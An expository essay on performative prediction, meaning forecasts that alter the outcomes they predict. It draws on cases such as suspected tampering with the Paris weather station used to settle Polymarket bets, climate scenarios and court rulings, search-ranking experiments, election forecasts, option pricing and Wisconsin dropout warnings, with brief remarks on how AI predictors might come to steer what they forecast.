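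Prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. *People are making wildfire bets on prediction markets* (Paddison, 2026) reported warnings from experts that bets on wildfires could lead to disaster. A bettor can't cause a hurricane, but one person with a match can start a wildfire, and the bet provides a motive to do so that a forecast alone would not.

### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

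Betting may also have changed the official temperature record. In April 2026, traders on the prediction market Polymarket were betting on each day's highest temperature in Paris, as measured by a single weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the station's reading jumped unexpectedly by about 4°C on the evening of 6 April and 5°C on the evening of 15 April. Each jump set the station's high for the day. Bets on the two days' temperatures totaled about $1.4 million, and each day's volume was more than double the usual amount.

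The second jump was especially odd. The temperature had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and begun to fall, as it normally would. It then rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, while the humidity dropped sharply. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) cites an analysis by the firm Bubblemaps, which found no such rise at any other station in the area. One trader had bet $119 on a higher temperature and made a $21,398 profit. People on internet forums speculated that somebody had held a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer to the sensor.

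The French weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and complained to the airport police about suspected tampering. CNN (2026) reported at the time that nobody had confirmed the cause. On 19 April, Polymarket switched its Paris bets to a station at another airport, Le Bourget. The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a statement from the French gambling regulator, ANJ. On 16 July, the regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket's website. Its main ground was that the site promoted illegal gambling, but *France blocks access to Polymarket website* (Kar-Gupta, 2026) reported that the regulator was also concerned about bets that people could manipulate. In July, the regulator still described the tampering only as possible.

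If somebody did heat the sensor, they changed the recorded temperature without changing the weather in Paris. But the recorded temperature is what a forecaster has to predict if their money or score depends on it, and this would include an AI forecaster that its developers tested against readings from that station. In August 2026 the prediction market Kalshi announced that it would use data from The Weather Company to settle some of its weather bets. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co. on Markets* (Gil, 2026) correctly described weather as something "humans have very little control over", but a thermometer by a runway is much easier to control.

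The case doesn't show a weather forecast changing its own target, because nobody went to the sensor in response to a forecast of 22°C. The suspected motive was money. But the market's odds, which are a kind of forecast, may have played a part. By the evening of 15 April, the day's high looked settled, so a bet on a higher one was very cheap. If the trader placed the whole $119 at one price, that price implied a chance of about half of one per cent. The lower the market's estimate of the chance of another rise in temperature, the more a bet on one would pay someone who could raise the thermometer's reading.

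Markets of this kind forecast very well. Crosier studied five years of Kalshi's temperature bets in seven American cities and found that, by the end of the first hour of trading, the market's forecast error was about 10% lower than that of the best single public forecast. Bettors get paid for being right, which encourages them to gather information and share it through the price. But a market that settles on a sensor reading pays them the same amount if they are right because they tampered with the sensor.

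### Why weather models are harmless

Weather forecasts leave the weather alone mainly because their readers can't do much to change it. This protects against a forecast steering the outcome, regardless of what is going on inside the model, but the protection depends on what the model is asked to predict. A general-purpose predictor, which answers questions on any subject, would have this protection when asked about tomorrow's wind, but not when asked about the damage the wind will do or about a bank run. The protection also may not extend to the climate at the end of the century, which depends partly on how much people emit in the meantime.

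Weather models also don't represent the people who read their forecasts, only physical conditions such as wind and humidity. A weather model can't predict that a forecast of a 70% chance of rain would empty the parks and a forecast of 40% would not, so that difference can't affect which number it gives. A general-purpose predictor, however, needs information about people to answer questions about elections or prices, and any large body of human writing it learns from will include a good deal about how people respond to predictions.

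Developers can easily lose this protection without noticing. Suppose they train a model on past hurricanes to predict damage from wind and rainfall alone. The model has no explicit representation of people, but the damage in its records occurred in places that had received warnings, where many residents had boarded up their windows. The model has therefore learned how much damage storms do when people have read a forecast, and its predictions would be too low if the warnings stopped. Its predictions depend on how readers respond to forecasts, even though nobody designed them to, but this does not amount to steering.

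Finally, weather models learn from past weather, which their forecasts cannot change. A general-purpose predictor could have the same protection if its developers trained it only on records from before its release and did not later select or adjust it based on how its published predictions turned out. Of the three protections, this is the only one developers could keep while letting people ask the predictor about anything.

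## Do climate projections change the climate?

Unlike a forecast of tomorrow's rain, a published climate projection can change the outcome it predicts. The temperature in 2100 depends heavily on how much carbon dioxide people emit before then. Some of the people in governments, courts and companies who influence those emissions read climate projections, and they have decades to act on them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) lists climate forecasts, along with economic and election forecasts, as predictions that alter what they predict, because climate forecasts shape policies that affect later weather.

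Reading a climate projection may change how much carbon dioxide people emit, but not how strongly the planet responds to it. Climate models are therefore only partly an example of prediction without influence.

### What readers can and can't change

In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, estimated that every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. The true figure depends on physics, chemistry and how much of the gas the oceans and plants absorb, and the IPCC's estimate does not change it.

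Emissions depend on what people build, burn and vote for, which climate modellers don't try to predict. They start from a *scenario*, a possible path for future emissions and land use, and calculate the warming that would follow. The result is a *projection*, of the form "if emissions follow this path, the world will probably warm by this much". Gavin Schmidt (2026) explains in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* that modellers avoid the word "prediction" because nobody could easily have foreseen events such as the Paris Agreement, fracking or the fall in the price of renewable energy.

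Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, calculated that the world would be about 2.9°C warmer in 2100 than in the late nineteenth century (range 2.2 to 3.9°C) if countries kept their 2025 climate policies and added no others. Suppose this figure alarms governments, they tighten their policies, and the world warms by only 2.2°C. The projection would have helped prevent the warming it described, but it wouldn't have been wrong, because it applied only if countries kept their 2025 policies.

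The reaction function therefore depends on what the model predicts. If a model predicts the temperature in 2100 unconditionally, the function may slope downward, because a higher published figure may persuade people to emit less. If it predicts the warming that would follow from a stated path of emissions, the function is close to flat.

A projection can affect the warming it predicts unless its stated path covers everything that readers might change in response. People alarmed by a projection could, without changing their emissions, spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. The world would then warm less than projected for the same amount of carbon dioxide. Modellers account for most such possibilities by also specifying other gases, air pollution and land use. They study deliberate dimming of sunlight in a separate project.

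Readers can also forget that a projection is conditional. Schmidt complains that consultants and banks have used projections as though they were real predictions. A bank that does this is relying on an unconditional forecast, and other readers of the same projection may help make that forecast false.

### From a model run to the temperature

A Dutch court case shows how a projection can affect emissions. In 2007 the IPCC reported that, in scenarios with fairly low warming, developed countries cut their emissions to 25–40% below 1990 levels by 2020. Urgenda, a Dutch environmental group, sued its government for planning to do less. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered a cut of at least 25%, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in 2019. The government closed a coal power station in Amsterdam years early to help comply.

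In an interview with Carbon Brief, Prof Detlef van Vuuren, the Dutch modeller who has coordinated much of the work on scenarios, recalled that the judge gave the IPCC report a higher status than other scientific literature because the government had accepted it. A range of numbers from scenario studies had become a legal obligation.

The evidence for the links in this chain varies a good deal:

1. **From model runs to IPCC reports.** This link is very well documented. Modelling groups run a shared set of scenarios in an international project called CMIP, now in its seventh round, CMIP7. Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, describe runs from the previous round as the "backbone" of the IPCC's 2021 report on physical science.
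2. **From reports to targets.** The evidence is good where somebody had to give reasons, as the Dutch judges did. It is harder to know what persuaded a parliament or a negotiator.
3. **From targets to laws.** Many targets never get this far. The CMIP7 scenario for current policies leaves out pledges that no actual policy supports, and its emissions in 2030 are higher than countries have promised.
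4. **From laws to emissions.** Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser compared 133 countries in 2020 and found that each new climate law went with a fall of about 1.8% in emissions per unit of economic output after the first three years. Countries that pass such laws may differ in other ways, so the laws may not have caused all of this.
5. **From emissions to temperature.** The physics is solid, but one country's effect is minute. At the IPCC's central estimate, avoiding ten million tonnes of carbon dioxide makes the world less than five millionths of a degree cooler.

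The Netherlands roughly achieved the 25% cut in 2020, but the pandemic had kept people at home that year. Even with a named report, a written judgment and a closed power station, it is hard to tell how much of the fall in emissions came from the court's order, and it would be harder to tell how much came from the original model runs.

### Judging a projection after people have reacted

If readers can change emissions, comparing a projected temperature with the actual one may misjudge the model. The projection could miss because people heeded it, even if the model is good, or match only because the model's errors happened to cancel. A fairer test would be whether the model got the warming right for the emissions that actually occurred.

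Hausfather, Drake and colleagues came close to doing this in their 2020 paper, *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. They compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with observations up to 2017 or the year the projection ended. They first compared the rate of warming over time. Ten projections were consistent with observations, four had too much warming, and three had too little.

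They then corrected for *forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other influences cause, measured in watts per square metre. Suppose a model projected 1°C of warming from a 2-watt increase in forcing, but forcing rose by only 1.5 watts and the world warmed by 0.75°C. The projected temperature was too high, but the model was right about the warming per watt. After this correction, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

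The best-known projection to benefit came from the NASA scientist James Hansen, whose work featured in testimony to the US Congress in 1988. The middle of his three scenarios, which he thought was perhaps the most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54%. Much of the error came from overestimating methane and halocarbons, a family of industrial gases. The warming he projected for a given amount of forcing was consistent with what happened.

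A projection from 1970 passed the simple temperature comparison but failed the corrected one. Several models of that period ignored the time the oceans take to warm up, so they projected too much warming for a given rise in greenhouse gases. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which partly cancelled the first error.

This is good evidence that the models captured the main physics, with some qualifications. A projection counted as "consistent" if its difference from observations could be zero within the margin of error, so a wider margin made it easier to pass. Hausfather and colleagues also scored each projection's accuracy, and the average was 0.69 out of 1 both before and after correcting for forcing, because the correction helped some projections and hurt others. The correction also assumes that warming rises in proportion to forcing, which worked poorly for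 Hansen's lowest scenario, where forcing stopped growing after 2000.

Forcing isn't quite the same as emissions, either. A model might be wrong about how much of the emitted carbon dioxide stays in the air, and the correction would remove that error from the comparison along with any error about human behaviour. In CMIP7, most runs will start from emissions of carbon dioxide rather than its concentration in the air, so later comparisons should be able to test for this error too.

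The comparison covered only global average temperature. In *Climate Models for Guiding Action*, Winsberg, Morrison and Harvard argue that global models often can't reliably answer the local questions policymakers ask, such as how rainfall will change around the Great Lakes, even though the models' detailed output makes it look as if they can.

Scoring projections on warming per watt also removes a possible reason for modellers to try to influence emissions. If they were judged on the uncorrected temperature, they could score better by persuading people to follow the emissions path in their projection. Warming per watt already takes account of the path people followed, so they would gain nothing from this. Developers might use conditional questions in a similar way for AI predictors.

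No correction can show what would have happened if nobody had published the projections. Michalak and Platt (2026), in *The Algorithmic Planet*, point out that forecasters can check today's forecast against tomorrow's weather, but there is only one Earth on which to study the climate. The hurricane and heatwave studies had many places to compare, but climate researchers can't compare our Earth with one where people never heard about global warming.

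### Ozone

The ozone layer is probably the clearest case of people preventing an environmental change that scientists had predicted. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later strengthened it into an almost complete ban.

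The ozone layer is now slowly recovering. According to a 2022 assessment for the United Nations, ozone should return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066. A 1974 prediction that CFC use would keep growing and destroy most of the ozone would have been self-defeating, since it would have failed largely because governments took such warnings seriously. A conditional prediction that most of the ozone would disappear if CFC use kept growing could still be right.

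Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues worked out this conditional version in 2009 by simulating a world that had never regulated these chemicals, in which production grew by 3% a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone present in 1980 had gone by 2065. Skin-burning ultraviolet radiation had more than doubled by 2060 in the northern summer at middle latitudes. Nobody can check this result directly, but scientists can check the same chemistry against the ozone losses that did occur. The 3% growth rate is an assumption, and slower growth would have delayed the damage.

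Predictions probably did a great deal to bring about the original ozone treaty. A British team had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but scientists' models had not predicted it, and they were still arguing about its cause when governments signed. The negotiators therefore relied largely on forecasts of future losses. The later, stricter rules came after measurements had shown that chlorine from CFCs was causing the hole, so governments were also responding to existing damage. Chemical companies also developed substitutes, which made a ban cheaper.

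CFCs are halocarbons and trap heat, so the treaty that restricted them to protect the ozone layer also slowed global warming. Hansen's middle scenario assumed halocarbon emissions that turned out too high, probably largely because people had acted on a different group of scientists' predictions about ozone.

### The highest emissions scenario

Climate scientists have recently dropped their most extreme scenario, and people disagree about whether the warnings based on it helped to prevent it. The scenario, RCP8.5, was published in 2011 and named for its forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre. It had carbon dioxide emissions tripling by 2100 and coal use rising fivefold. Hausfather calculates that its successor, SSP5-8.5, would lead to about 4.7°C of warming by 2100. The highest CMIP7 scenario, in which countries roll back their climate policies, reaches 3.3°C.

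Van Vuuren and colleagues wrote that the old high emission levels "have become implausible". They gave three reasons: the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy, and recent trends in emissions. They didn't estimate how much each contributed or give probabilities for the new scenarios.

President Trump responded that the old projections had been "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" But a high-emissions projection isn't wrong just because emissions stayed lower. Van Vuuren compared making one to checking how late you might arrive in Paris if there were traffic jams, which isn't a mistake even if you arrive on time.

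Lower emissions don't show that the warning worked either. One would expect them if people heeded the scenario, but also if it was never likely in the first place. Liebreich, in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, takes the second view and says that calling the scenario "no longer" plausible is a fig leaf for people who relied on it for too long. Pielke, in *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, compares the reasoning behind such a scenario to predicting that a boy who grew a foot between the ages of 12 and 16 will be nine feet tall at 28. By that analogy, crediting the warning with averting the scenario would be like crediting a doctor with keeping the boy under nine feet.

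Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) accept part of this criticism in *On the death of RCP8.5*. RCP8.5 was a worst case, at around the 90th percentile of the available scenarios without new climate policy, but many people had wrongly presented it as business as usual. The paper therefore compares current policies with the average of the no-new-policy scenarios instead. That average led to about 3.5°C of warming by 2100, compared with 2.8°C under an early version of the CMIP7 current-policy scenario. By this measure, policy and technology together have lowered expected warming by about 0.7°C, rather than the 1.7°C obtained by measuring from RCP8.5.

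The 0.7°C figure seems a more reasonable estimate, but it isn't a measurement because, as its authors say, nobody knows what emissions would have been without these changes. Many of the scenarios they averaged date from the late 2010s and already include some of the earlier fall in clean energy costs, so the comparison may miss some progress. Climate Action Tracker, a separate group, lowered its estimate of warming under current policies from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2026.

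Only part of the 0.7°C can be due to climate projections, and nobody knows how large a part. Solar power shows why. Bell Labs developed early solar cells in the 1950s, before global warming was a political issue. The US government paid for more research in the 1970s, when it was worried about oil supplies. Germany and Japan then subsidised solar panels, which brought the price down, and China later invested heavily in making them. Concern about the climate motivated some of these decisions, but so did energy security and the hope of building an export industry. Once solar power was cheap, people bought it whether or not they had seen a climate projection.

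People also react to heatwaves and floods they have lived through, which would have happened without any models. Projections plausibly helped to reduce emissions, since governments would have had little reason to agree on limits to future warming if nobody had predicted any. But the evidence doesn't support a numerical estimate of how much emissions change when the projections change.

### Did the models make delay look safe?

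A projection can also encourage people to emit more. Critics have argued that this happened with projections that included removing carbon dioxide from the air, for example by planting forests or by burning crops for energy and storing the carbon underground.

The argument concerns *integrated assessment models*, which combine the economy, energy and land use to produce emissions paths for climate models. Researchers often use them to find the cheapest way to meet a temperature target. The calculation gives less weight to costs in the distant future, so if the model allows large-scale carbon removal later in the century, the cheapest path tends to cut emissions more slowly now and rely heavily on removal later. Politicians see that the target is still within reach and feel less pressure to act. Emissions stay high, so meeting the target then does require removal. Assuming that removal will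 be available could therefore help create a future that depends on it, even if the technology never works on that scale.

Hausfather found that the CMIP7 scenarios with the least warming at the end of the century include between 655 billion and 2,360 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide removal by 2150. The higher figure is about 60 years of emissions at today's rate, and many of the removal methods are still at an early stage.

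Van Vuuren doesn't think the models delayed climate policy. He told Carbon Brief that even with carbon removal included, the scenarios in the last IPCC report required a 43% cut in emissions by 2030 to meet the 1.5°C target. Governments are far from making that cut, so they were hardly following the models. He added that politicians who wanted to delay had plenty of other ways to do it.

He also argued that removal is now unavoidable for the 1.5°C target. He estimated that the world can emit about 100 billion tonnes more before exceeding it. If emissions stayed at 40 billion tonnes a year for five years and then fell steadily to zero over the next twenty, they would total 600 billion tonnes. Meeting the target would then require removing the other 500 billion. He blamed this on "our inaction", not the models.

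The 43% figure is a fair reply to the claim that the modelling supported waiting. The arithmetic is a weaker defence, because it shows that the world now needs removal but not why governments failed to act earlier. The numbers would be the same if the critics were right. An excuse can also persuade people who never read the details. Van Vuuren accepted that some readers might misinterpret a scenario if they didn't realise how much removal it included, and he had begun to worry about whether such amounts were achievable. In 2018 he and his colleagues published scenarios that minimised removal through more renewable energy and changes in diet.

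Neither side can show what governments would have done if the models had left removal out. But the dispute shows how a set of conditional projections could affect policy through the scenarios it contains, even if every projection were correct in the sense that the stated emissions would lead to the stated warming. Somebody has to choose the scenarios, because a full climate model takes too much computing time to run for more than a few. If they chose scenarios to frighten or reassure readers, they would be steering, even though the model only calculated the consequences of each one.

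## How much have published predictions been shown to change behaviour?

With some predictions about people, unlike with climate projections, researchers can show different predictions to similar groups and compare what the groups do. The measured effects vary widely. Moving a page down one place in search results cuts its clicks by almost half, while labelling a pupil as likely to drop out of school may well have no effect.

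### Search results

A search engine ranks pages partly by predicting which of them a user will want. People tend to click on whatever comes first, so the ranking also affects what they choose. Ordinary records can't separate this effect from the accuracy of the prediction, because the top page may get the most clicks for being the best answer or simply for being at the top.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, separated them with a browser extension. Whenever a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, too briefly for people to notice, and picked one of several arrangements at random. It might leave the results unchanged, swap the first with the second or third, or hide the advertisements, but it never added anything. Eighty-five people used the extension between September 2023 and January 2024, and the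 analysis covered 45,625 of their clicks, nearly all on Google.

In Google's own order, the first result got 43% of the clicks. When the extension moved the same result down one place, it got 24%, and when the extension moved it down two places, it lost more than half its clicks. Advertisements and shopping boxes reduced clicks further. On searches that normally displayed a shopping box, a result in second place below advertisements and shopping boxes got 66% fewer clicks than the same result at the top of a page without them.

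Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average, so the rankings tended to be self-fulfilling. But Google's first choice got more clicks in first place than other results did there, which suggests that Google's ranking also reflected what people wanted.

The participants were people whom the researchers knew or had contacted by email, not a random sample of internet users. Still, the European Commission had reported a similar effect for British users when it fined Google for favouring its own shopping service. Clicking takes little effort, and a user who dislikes a page can go straight back, so what people buy or believe may change much less than what they click on. Some rankings also have smaller effects. *Performative Power* (2022) draws on an earlier study of search advertising, in which the first slot got about one more click than the second for every 200 times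 an advertisement appeared. That was still an increase of 21%, because people rarely click on advertisements.

### An AI predictor that predicted nothing

People may react differently when the prediction is about them personally. Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, using Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first box always held $1. The second held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take it alone, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Participants didn't know the prediction, but they knew that the AI had already made it and that their choice couldn't change what was in the boxes.

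Taking both boxes pays a dollar more, whatever the second box holds. But someone who thinks the AI can predict their choice may reason that people who take only the second box usually find $3 in it, while people who take both usually find it empty.

The four studies had 1,305 participants in total. In the first, 41% of people gave up the sure dollar when they believed that an AI had filled the box, compared with 26% when they believed that a random wheel had. In the second, the figures were 45% for an AI, 42% for an AI that had first chatted with the participant, and 15.3% for a random generator. Combining the two studies, the AI raised the odds of giving up the dollar by a factor of 3.39, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.45 to 4.70. (Odds compare the people who gave up the dollar with those who kept it, so the percentage itself rose by less than this.)

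No algorithm predicted anything in these experiments. In the first study, for example, the program "predicted" that everybody would take only the second box.

Participants in these two studies saw no prediction before choosing, so the results measure the effect of believing that a predictor exists. They don't show whether different predictions have different effects, which is what the slope of a reaction function describes. Another of the studies comes closer to measuring that difference. In it, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. For about half of them it always predicted one box, and for the rest it always predicted two. The share of predictions that came true rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, because more people in the second group began taking both boxes.

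Naito and Shirado reasonably call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but ordinary learning could explain much of it. When the AI always predicts two boxes, the second box is always empty, so anyone who takes it alone gets nothing and has a good reason to switch. People could learn this from the payouts without any faith in the AI. But learning doesn't explain why 30.6% of that group still gave up the dollar in the fifth round, twice the rate with the random generator.

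It is also unclear why so many people gave up the dollar. Naito and Shirado think that participants treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted. If *p* is the chance that the AI is right, then on this reasoning the second box alone is worth 3*p* dollars on average and both boxes are worth 1 + 3(1 − *p*) dollars, so taking one box is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. Participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, and those who gave up the dollar didn't rate it clearly higher than those who kept it. Some said they took only the second box because they had expected the AI to predict the safe choice of both, but under the rules that prediction would have left them with nothing. Confusion may therefore explain part of the effect, although everyone had passed a comprehension test.

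The remaining study asked 303 people about imaginary situations. In one, an employer has already decided whether to offer them a job, based on a prediction of whether they will go to interviews elsewhere. They must choose whether to accept another interview. Across the situations, people gave up the extra opportunity 10.6% of the time when there was no predictor, 26.7% when the predictor was an AI and 36.6% when it was a human expert. People therefore don't seem to react this way only to AI predictions.

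### Election forecasts

If an election forecast makes one candidate look almost certain to win, voters on both sides may decide that their votes won't matter.

In the first of two experiments in *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) had 4,151 Americans read about an imaginary Senate race and see a candidate's expected share of the vote, the equivalent chance of winning, or both. An expected share of 55% corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. People who saw only the 55% expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, but people who saw only the 87% expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide. Even so, about 93% said they would vote, whichever version they saw.

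People can say they will vote without paying anything, so the second experiment charged them to vote. Its 1,171 players each started with $15 and joined one of two teams. In each of five rounds, they saw a randomly chosen forecast and could pay $1 to vote for their team. They gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Compared with a forecast of even odds, a forecast win probability 20 points away from 50% reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points, and one 40 points away reduced it by 6.9. Changing the forecast share of the vote had no detectable effect on voting.

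A fall in turnout changes the winner only if one side loses more votes than the other. In the game, players abstained at about the same rate whether their team was ahead or behind, so there was no evidence of such an imbalance. Westwood and colleagues argued that the 2016 presidential election may have been different because the websites that published forecasts had mostly left-leaning audiences.

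As a rough calculation, suppose that 30% of voters follow the forecasts, two-thirds of them support the favourite, and a 90% forecast keeps 6.9% of them at home. The favourite then loses about 1.4% of all votes and the opponent about 0.7%, so the favourite's lead shrinks by about 0.7 percentage points. Hillary Clinton, the favourite in 2016, lost Pennsylvania by 0.7 points and Michigan by 0.2. But the 30% and the two-thirds are made up, and people may not treat a presidential election like a game with a $1 fee. In *Response to FiveThirtyEight’s Podcast about our paper, “Projecting confidence”*, the researchers accepted that they could not tell from their work whether forecasts had decided the election.

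Nate Silver, founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, said the study should not have been published because its participants were underconfident rather than overconfident. People who saw an 87% chance of winning did put the chance at only 69.9% on average. But they also expected a landslide, which could keep them from voting even if they discounted the probability.

Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar experiments with Lucy Shen, objected that they had found no significant effect on whether people intended to vote in four studies with 854 participants. The reply was that a survey can't detect much change when nearly everybody says they will vote. Urminsky also pointed out that probabilities distort people's impressions least in close races, where a few missing votes matter most. The statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed the dispute in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election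 forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). He thought Urminsky and Shen's voting results were too noisy to settle anything, was generally sceptical that small interventions have large effects, and concluded he did not know whether forecasts could swing an election.

Voters in some French overseas territories used to vote after the exit polls had come out, until a reform moved their voting earlier. A study that Westwood and colleagues cite used this change to estimate that the exit polls had reduced turnout by 12 percentage points. Exit polls leave little doubt about who has won, though, so a less certain forecast would probably have a smaller effect.

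Forecasts may affect markets more easily than they affect votes. On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, FiveThirtyEight's live forecast handled some partial counts incorrectly and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. The odds of a Republican win on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50%, and the yield on US government bonds rose slightly. Traders may have been following the forecast, but they could also have misread the same early counts themselves.

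### A formula for option prices

Traders can make a predicted price come true by trading at it. An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula that calculates what an option should cost from the share's current price, the option's fixed price, the time left, the interest rate, and how much the share price tends to fluctuate. The economist Robert C. Merton, son of the sociologist Robert Merton, developed the theory further.

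The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened the same year. At first its prices often differed a lot from the formula's, but they later came to fit it well. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, argue that traders' use of the formula helped create this fit, rather than the formula describing a pattern that already existed. Traders bought options that looked cheap by the formula and sold those that looked expensive, which pushed prices towards its predictions. Markets also changed in ways that made the formula's assumptions more accurate. In 1987 the economist Stephen Ross judged option pricing the most successful theory in "all of economics" at explaining data (MacKenzie 2003, *An Equation and Its Worlds*).

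In October of that year, American share prices fell by about a fifth in one day, which was almost impossible under the formula's assumptions. The formula had earlier helped to make its own option prices accurate, but it may have contributed to the crash. Some large investors used portfolio insurance, a strategy based on the formula, to limit their losses, and it required them to sell more and more as prices fell. MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, use the crash as their main example of how trading based on a model can undermine the model's assumptions.

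The economist Mark Rubinstein tested the formula against option prices before and after the crash. An article by an Edinburgh sociology professor, reposted by Today in the Markets, reports that prices no longer fitted the formula afterwards. Traders now charged more than the formula implied for options that protect against a large fall, presumably because they had just lived through one. They kept using the formula but adjusted its inputs.

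This history makes it plausible that the formula influenced traders, but it doesn't show by how much, because there was no comparable exchange whose traders had never seen the formula. Good traders might have found some of the same bargains without it, and trading became cheaper for other reasons too.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

When a school is warned that a pupil will drop out, it wants the warning to turn out wrong. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied a warning system that Wisconsin launched in 2012. The system uses more than 40 facts about each pupil, including test results and family income, to estimate their chance of finishing high school on time, then labels them as low, moderate or high risk.

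The labels sort pupils well. About 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. To test whether the labels affected graduation, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils whose scores were just above or below the line between two labels. These pupils are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in graduation rates at the line would probably be due to the label.

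Among 1,888 pupils near the cutoff, a high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. If the central estimate is right, the effect is large, roughly the difference between a below-average school and a good one. But nearly a decade of records from a whole state was not enough to tell whether the label had any effect. The study also compares one label with another, so it can't measure what would have happened if Wisconsin had never built the system.

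Randomised trials of similar systems elsewhere found little effect. In one, about half of 73 schools adopted a warning system, and after a year they had slightly fewer pupils who were often absent than the others. The system had no effect on suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

Staff in Wisconsin's schools saw the predictions only if they chose to log on, and about a third of districts did not do so regularly. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state didn't tell schools how to respond to a score, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. One school might have arranged tutoring for a high-risk pupil while another did nothing.

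A label could also do harm. *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes Kennise Perry, a former pupil who thought her schools had probably considered her high risk. She told The Markup that such labels mean "you're not even giving them a chance". If teachers expect less of pupils labelled high risk, their lower expectations could cancel some of the benefit of extra help. Her remark illustrates how this might happen but isn't evidence of how often it does.

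The system's scores were consistently too pessimistic. Successful warnings would have this effect, but the errors were much too large for that to be the main reason. Among White pupils given about a 35% chance of graduating on time, around 80% did, and a label that adds about 5 points can't explain most of that difference.

### The pandemic projections of March 2020

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London projected that COVID-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if neither governments nor individuals responded. A week later, the British government ordered people to stay at home.

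The projections probably affected the timing or severity of the restrictions, but nobody can say by how much. Ministers and newspapers paid them a lot of attention, but ministers could also see Italian hospitals running out of beds, other countries closing their schools, and deaths rising at home. Many people had begun to avoid each other before the government told them to. The projections reached the whole country at once, so researchers can't compare it with a similar region that went without them.

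Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025) point out in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* that when people heed a forecast and this makes it look wrong, they may trust the next one less.

### What makes the effect large or small

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses two measures that help compare these cases. *Sensitivity* is a limit on how far outcomes can shift when a model changes by a given amount, and a sensitivity of zero means the model has no influence. *Performative power* is the largest average change in people's behaviour that a company could cause by changing what its system does. For clicks on Google's first result, the browser experiment implies a performative power of at least 0.27, because swapping the first and third results lowered the chance of a click by 27 percentage points. An experiment tries only a few alternatives, so it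 can show that this power is at least a certain size but not that it is small. Likewise, the weak evidence from Wisconsin doesn't show that the same predictions would have little effect if schools used them differently.

A prediction with more readers will usually have more influence, but its influence also depends on how much control those readers have over the outcome. Millions of people follow election forecasts, and each has one vote. Far fewer people traded options in Chicago, but they could move prices because they bought and sold in large quantities. One school counsellor who reads a dropout warning may be enough to change the outcome, if the counsellor has time and money to spend on the pupil.

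Readers who trust a prediction are more likely to act on it, and they don't always need evidence to trust it. Naito and Shirado told participants nothing about the AI's record, yet participants thought it was better than chance. Those who knew more about AI were also more likely to give up the dollar, so ignorance of the technology doesn't explain the effect. Election forecasters have huge audiences, although the political scientists Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood argue that presidential elections are too rare for anybody to establish how good the forecasts are. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) discusses their paper. None of these studies measured how people respond to public forecasts from an AI system whose long record they can check, and that response could be considerably stronger.

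Trust can also change as people see how predictions turn out. In a computer simulation by Góis and colleagues, each player compares the public forecast with their own expectations and gives more weight to whichever has been more accurate. Under such a rule, self-fulfilling forecasts gain influence over time and self-defeating ones lose it. Real people may adjust more slowly. In Naito and Shirado's five-round game, the AI's accuracy rose, but participants' estimates of it stayed at about 58%.

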